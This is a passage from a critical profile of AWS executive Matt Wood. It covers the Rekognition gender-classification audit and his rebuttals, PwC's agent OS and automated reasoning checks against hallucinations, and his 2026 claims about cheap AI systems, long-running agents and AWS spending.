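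The test photographs came from the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of parliamentarians' faces compiled for Gender Shades. In it, 44.6% of the faces were women's and 46.4% were darker-skinned, whereas only 5.4% were darker-skinned in one widely used collection. The researchers grouped the faces as "darker" or "lighter" using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatologist's classification of skin types. On 21 August 2018 they ran the photographs through each service, took the gender label with the higher confidence score and counted the wrong ones. They left out faces that a service failed to detect.

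Rekognition was wrong on 8.66% of faces overall. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women. Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%, so on that group the service was doing only moderately better than chance. The differences between each company's best and worst group, in percentage points, were:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
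| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Buolamwini told O'Brien that Amazon was "where their competitors were a year ago". The table also suggests that companies could fix much of the problem within months, though a company might improve on this set of photographs without improving as much on others.

### Wood's objections and the replies

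Wood called the paper and an accompanying newspaper article "misleading" in his third post, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Buolamwini answered him point by point. On 3 April, 26 AI researchers published an open letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Tech By Turing Award Winner* (2019), the signers included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won computing's highest prize, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Some signers had an interest in the dispute, including Gebru and employees of Amazon's competitors Google and Microsoft.

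Wood complained mainly that the audit had tested facial analysis but presented the result as a finding about facial recognition. He was right that a 31% error rate for gender is not a 31% rate of false matches. The researchers were partly responsible for the confusion because, as he noted, the paper described its subject as "commercial facial recognition products". But the finding that Rekognition mislabelled darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men does not depend on how the software matches faces. Buolamwini also pointed out that police can use gender to narrow a search, as Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reported. At the audit's error rate, an officer who filtered for women would miss nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

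He went further and called the two functions "completely different" in their technology and training data. The open letter's signers disagreed, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. They said that many researchers see the two as closely related and that face-recognition data can be used to train analysis models. Outsiders could not settle the point because only Amazon knew how it had built Rekognition. The letter also claimed, more cautiously, that bias in one function is "cause for concern in the other", and later evidence supports this. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. This is evidence about the industry rather than Rekognition,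 which Wood had said could not be downloaded for testing outside AWS.

Wood had a better point than his critics allowed when he objected that the researchers had not given the confidence levels behind their results, since these can change a score a great deal. Counting only results with at least 99% confidence, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the earlier test, compared with 16.97% in the audit. But such a threshold improves the score by leaving out faces the software is unsure about, so a fair comparison would also include the number of faces left out from each group. Buolamwini replied that a system can be confident and wrong, and that users often keep the default settings. The threshold Wood recommended to police was for matching faces, which the audit had not tested.

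Wood also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition, because Amazon had significantly improved it in November 2018. He was right about the timing, since the audit took place in August, and anyone deciding whether to buy Rekognition in January 2019 would have wanted newer figures. But this is a weak criticism of the audit, because the researchers had tested the service Amazon was selling at the time. Buolamwini added that some customers keep using old versions and asked how many had moved to the new one.

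The most substantial part of his reply was Amazon's own test of the new version. Amazon had classified the gender of more than 12,000 faces, 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found "no significant difference in accuracy" across them. An error rate of 31% among 1,000 women would mean about 310 mistakes, which would be obvious in the results. If the test was sound, either the November update had fixed most of the problem or Amazon's photographs were much easier to classify.

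Outsiders could not tell which, because Wood gave no error rates. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had not described the photographs well enough for anyone to assess them. The open letter added that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, as Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition* reported. Skin tone varies widely among people Amazon would have labelled South Asian or Hispanic, so a group average could hide a high error rate among the darkest-skinned women. The obvious way to resolve the disagreement was to run the new version on the audit's photographs and publish the results for each group, but Wood did not do this in his post.

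In its second test, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million faces from MegaFace, a research collection, and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. As with the rerun of the ACLU's test, Wood gave no figure for missed matches. The test measured face matching, so its result has no bearing on gender labels.

He also wrote that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the audit and that the researchers had not acknowledged its offers to collaborate. The open letter said that the photographs were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft had obtained comparable results without one by following the published method. Those companies were checking the earlier study of their own products, so their results showed that a company could repeat the method but did not confirm the 31% for Rekognition. On collaboration, O'Brien reported that Buolamwini had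 emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer. She said she "didn't know their reaction would be quite so hostile".

Wood's objections limit what readers can conclude from the audit about police searches, but they do not invalidate its finding about gender classification in August 2018. His claim that the newer version no longer had the problem may have been true, but readers could not verify it independently.

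### Regulation, the police pause and generative AI

By this time both sides wanted some government involvement. In his January post, Wood said AWS was interested in working with policymakers on "guidance and/or legislation" and with academics on standard tests. Anandkumar told Quartz that she wanted effective rules that would not stop research (*AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*).

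They disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, asked Congress that May to halt police adoption until regulation was in place. She argued that governments could abuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy". More accurate software would resolve most of the complaints Wood addressed in his posts, but not this one, because an error-free system would be more useful for mass surveillance. Wood's reply to this concern was the one he had given in June 2018, that customers must obey the law and AWS's rules and that AWS would cut off those who did not. AWS could do so only if it found out about the abuse, and Amazon would not tell Gizmodo whether it monitored even the thresholds.

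In June 2020, during widespread US protests over racial equity, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, which it extended the following year until further notice. Forrester's *A Flash-Point Week For Facial Recognition* describes the original decision alongside IBM's withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition and Microsoft's refusal to sell the technology to US police without a national law. It attributes all three decisions to wide concern about how people were using facial recognition, without crediting any one study or executive. The pause went further than the safeguards Wood had proposed in 2018, but it was voluntary, unlike the legal ban he had argued against.

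Much as with Rekognition's threshold, AWS supplied the access controls that Wood described for Amazon Q in 2023, and the customer was responsible for setting them correctly.

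## PwC and the return to AWS

PwC, a network of accounting and consulting firms, announced on 29 October 2024 that Wood had joined as its US and global commercial technology and innovation officer (PwC, 2024). He was responsible for its "commercial technology strategy", roughly the tools it sold to clients or used in its work for them, and he sat on the US firm's operating committee. He stayed for 19 months. Nearly all the public information about his work there comes from PwC, which had an interest in clients believing the work had gone well.

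### Agent OS

In March 2025 PwC launched agent OS, a platform for building and running AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Large companies were getting agents from several suppliers, and an agent inside one supplier's sales software could not easily hand work to an agent inside another's accounting system. In the launch post, *PwC launches AI agent operating system to revolutionize AI workflows for enterprises*, Wood (2025) called agent OS a "switchboard" between them. A user drags agents into order on a screen, and the platform passes work from one to the next. PwC was selling the software to coordinate agents, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the models.

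An agent with access to many systems can do damage in any of them. According to SiliconANGLE's *How PwC is scaling enterprise AI with strategy and agent OS AI* (2025), the platform scanned code for flaws, kept passwords in a protected store and checked an agent's identity before letting it use a tool. Controls like these limit what an agent can reach, but they do much less to stop it from making a bad decision with a tool it is allowed to use.

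In his post, Wood promised workflows "up to 10x faster than traditional methods" but did not describe the comparison. Some of his other figures were estimates for hypothetical customers, such as a bank that could cut manual review time by 70%. Others were results from real but unnamed clients, including a hospitality company that had cut review times by "up to 94%". PwC already had these client results when it announced agent OS, so they may show what its consultants could do with agents in general rather than what the platform added.

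SiliconANGLE named three clients that June. Wyndham Hotels reviewed its brand standards 90% faster and halved the handling time in its contact centre. Cross Insurance cut the cost of handling quotes by 20%, and Southwest Airlines halved its planning time on a software project. Named clients are better evidence than unnamed ones, because a company can object to a false figure about itself. But SiliconANGLE disclosed that its video operation was PwC's paid media partner, and it didn't explain in the article how the gains were measured.

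It is also unclear how finished the product was at launch. Wood's March post listed AWS among the clouds where customers could run agent OS. In July, *PwC expands agent OS to AWS, bringing Bedrock and AWS-native tools* (Hayes, Supplee and Hood, 2025) announced support for AWS as a major expansion. Either the March claim was premature or the July version was much better suited to AWS.

### Fifteen million lines of code

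PwC's *Operating Committee* page credits teams under Wood's leadership with "analyzing over 15 million lines of code" to modernise critical systems, but does not break the total down by client. It also says he was instrumental in launching over 100 AWS services, whereas the Milken Institute had named six.

Southwest Airlines managed crew attendance and leave with an old application that had little documentation, so understanding how it worked relied largely on employees' memory. According to the case study *Southwest Airlines uses GenAI to turn legacy code into modernisation-ready requirements*, PwC used generative AI to derive a list of what the replacement had to do from the source code. Southwest's specialists then checked and refined the list in workshops.

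SiliconANGLE reported that the airline accepted 90% of the AI-generated "user stories", short descriptions of something a user needs the software to do. That is a respectable figure, and the people who accepted them knew the system. But the figure covers only the stories the model wrote. If the model missed a rule in the old code, such as a special case for crew who fall ill abroad, the acceptance rate would not reflect the omission. The 15 million lines are even weaker evidence, since they measure how much code went in, not how much of the analysis was right.

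### Automated reasoning checks

On 3 December 2024, five weeks after announcing Wood's appointment, PwC signed a collaboration agreement with AWS. In its press release, PwC (2024) promoted automated reasoning checks, a new feature of Amazon Bedrock, as the "first and only" safeguard of its kind against hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. PwC planned to use the checks in a medical and legal review product and in call centres.

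PwC was promoting a partner's product that it planned to build into its own offerings, and Amazon was also a PwC client. The release quotes an AWS vice president and two customers but not Wood. His history made him a natural advocate for the deal, but the deal may well have been under way before he joined PwC.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the two stages of the checks. In the first, language models translate a company's written policy into formal rules, and later translate each question and answer into statements that use the same variables. In the second, a solver, which is a program that works out what follows logically from a set of statements, tests whether the answer fits the rules.

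A handbook might allow full-time staff to take parental leave only after they have worked for more than 12 months. If a full-time employee of eight months asks a chatbot whether she can take this leave, it might wrongly answer yes.

```
rule 1:    full-time and months > 12   =>  eligible
rule 2:    full-time and months <= 12  =>  not eligible

premises:  full-time = true, months = 8
claim:     eligible = true
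result:    INVALID (the claim contradicts rule 2)
```

The second rule matters because the first establishes only who qualifies, not who doesn't. Without the second rule, the solver would report the answer as "satisfiable", meaning that it could be true but does not follow.

Now suppose the model that read the handbook missed the 12-month condition:

```
rule:      full-time  =>  eligible

premises:  full-time = true, months = 8
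claim:     eligible = true
result:    VALID
```

The solver correctly derives the answer from the rule, but the rule is wrong, so the employee gets a false answer with a mathematical proof. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* uses the same missing condition as an example. Errors can also enter when a model translates the question. If it translates "2 years" as two months, the solver will reject a correct answer of yes.

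AWS guards against the second kind of error by having several models translate each question and answer separately and flagging cases where they disagree. That does not help with the missing condition, because every model would be translating into the same faulty policy. Someone who knows the handbook has to read the rules or test them with cases whose answers are already known. AWS provides tools for both. The checks also cover only what the policy has variables for, and they report problems without blocking the answer, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

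When PwC praised the checks they were still a preview. AWS released them generally in August 2025, advertising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). That November its researchers posted their own evaluation, in which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported "soundness" above 99%. A later version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives the counts behind that figure for one benchmark, at the strictest setting:

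| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the policy | 169 | 962 |
| Answer does not follow | 10 | 548 |

Soundness here means the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrongful approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. But a customer who sees an approval wants to know how often approvals are right, and 10 of the 179 approvals were wrong, about one in 18. The checks also approved only 15% of the answers that deserved approval. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, was about 42%. AWS may have based its 99% figure on other data, but anyone who read it as general accuracy would be badly misled.

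The strict checks do wrongly approve fewer answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, simply asked to judge the same answers, wrongly approved 35 of them, but it also correctly approved 400, more than twice as many as the checks did. The strict checks could still suit a drug company that has to defend every statement, while a call centre using them would have to rewrite or recheck most of its correct answers.

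### A new post under marketing

In May 2026 Wood returned to AWS in the new role of chief AI and technology officer, reporting to Julia White, the company's chief marketing officer. White announced the appointment in an internal memo that GeekWire saw. She wrote that he would be "deeply engaged" with the teams developing AWS services, work directly with customers, pass their needs back to the product teams, and represent the company at events.

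Wood's reporting line suggests that he does not run Amazon's AI research, though his title could imply it. Peter DeSantis leads the division that combines AI models, custom chips and quantum computing. Wood can tell engineers what customers want, and they probably listen because of his experience, but GeekWire's account does not indicate that he decides which models Amazon trains. The post looks like a much more senior version of his first AWS job as an evangelist. His public remarks since May are therefore part of his job, and it is hard to separate his own opinions from AWS's sales case.

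### Cheap systems and long-running agents

Wood's main prediction is that AI systems will become as easy to build as websites. In *AWS AI Chief On Making AI ‘Cheap And Easy,’ OpenAI Strategy* (Haranas, 2026), he told CRN that 30 years ago there were perhaps 10 or 12 really big websites and creating another was intimidating. Now it is cheap and quick. He counts "6 or 12" economically valuable uses of AI today and expects "millions and millions and millions" of equally large systems inside organisations.

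The comparison works well for the cost of building. AI coding tools already make software much cheaper to write, and services such as Bedrock spare customers from running their own models. It works less well for the cost of use, because an agent needs new computation for every step it takes, while a web server can send the same page to another visitor for almost nothing. Most websites also did not become large or valuable just because they were cheap to build.

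He also expects agents to work for much longer. In September he told CRN that they would run for "hours, days, weeks, years" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With 'Elastic Pricing'*). He foresees many small, specialised agents, perhaps one for each employee, customer or transaction, rather than one large agent that tries to do everything. Customers would pay only while an agent is in use. AWS and OpenAI were building the "harness" for these agents, the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its work.

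By 1 December the two companies had released an early version. OpenAI (2026) said that Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents for OpenAI was in public preview and helped agents "maintain context across longer tasks", which is still some way short of working for years. An idle agent can easily stay switched on for months, but working well for that long is harder because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. Wood's small agents would help if each had a short task and something checked the result before the next agent started.

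Long runs also make agents harder to supervise, and Wood has said little in public about supervision since 2024. He told CRN that AWS's tools let customers build systems that are "verifiable" and secure, and that running OpenAI's models in a private environment protected sensitive data. Privacy controls keep outsiders away from the data, but they do not determine when an agent should stop and ask a person, or who is responsible for a mistake it made three weeks earlier. At re:Invent, chief executive Matt Garman, rather than Wood, set out AWS's plans for governing and securing agents, according to *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (Kelly, 2026). In the facial recognition dispute, Wood had named a rule he thought the government could reasonably set, but his reported remarks on agents include nothing as specific.

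### Spending and demand

Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 when Wood returned, and by September it had raised the plan to $220 billion. Wood told CRN that the company was "not investing this amount on a whim" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS’ $220B AI Plan Is Driving A Sales Flywheel Effect*). He argued that customers who use more AI also use more of AWS's ordinary computing and storage, which produces more data that they then use for more AI.

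The best support for him is AWS's backlog, the value of contracts that customers have signed but AWS has not yet fulfilled. It rose from $364 billion at the end of March to nearly $500 billion at the end of June, about three years of revenue at AWS's current rate. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told CRN that computing was so scarce and expensive that his firm could not do everything it wanted with AI. Copie gains from AWS's growth, but a partner trying to flatter AWS would be unlikely to complain about its prices.

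So the demand is real, but it is less clear that the circle works as Wood described, because a growing company might buy more AI and more storage without either causing the other. A signed contract also shows that a customer expects to benefit from AI, not that it has benefited.

### Failed pilots and junior engineers

In his re:Invent keynote on 3 December, Wood said that customers would face a lot of pressure to move from prototype to production, and advised them to "embrace the prototype" because that is where they learn fastest. He argued that people who try more succeed more, grow more confident and then try something larger. Reporters asked him afterwards about the high failure rate of AI pilots. *The State of AI in Business*, a 2025 MIT study cited by Mzekandaba, found that 95% of generative AI experiments and pilots had not delivered measurable financial results.

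Wood didn't dispute the failure rate. He answered that organisations that move quickly with AI are comfortable experimenting, "fail often and fail early", and keep a small "blast radius", meaning they limit the damage an experiment can do. For example, a team might let a prototype agent draft refunds but not send them. He said that a failed experiment normally produces information that changes the next one.

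This is sensible advice, and the most useful part is the limit on damage. The 95% is also less damning than it sounds, because a pilot can be useful without affecting the accounts, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. In PwC's own May 2025 survey, 66% of executives whose companies used agents reported higher productivity. Both that and the MIT figure could be true, because executives can notice a benefit long before anyone measures a profit.

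This argument is an incomplete reply to the study, though. Wood was careful to say that the next experiment would be different, "not more likely to succeed". If so, a company could keep learning for years without earning anything. To show that failed pilots help companies, he would need evidence that companies with many of them later did better than those with few, and Mzekandaba's report includes none. AWS also earns money from a prototype whether or not it works. Wood said in the same keynote that growing ambition translates "almost immediately, into demand for infrastructure". At PwC he had sold agent OS as a way to "move beyond AI experimentation", and White's memo cited helping customers do that as a reason for hiring him.

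He was equally positive about junior engineers, telling reporters that this was the best time to be one and to hire one. He said they bring experience from outside the organisation and "a healthy disregard for the impossible". An experienced engineer hired from a competitor would also bring outside experience. In May 2025 he had also said that AI was driving "the cost of programming down to zero" while raising the value of engineering and business problem-solving. Beginners have traditionally learned those skills by doing a lot of programming, so his two positions are consistent only if employers redesign the junior job. Wood did say that roles were blurring, with engineers taking on compliance work and project managers doing tasks that look like engineering. He did not give Amazon's hiring figures for entry-level engineers, which would be a better test of his claim.
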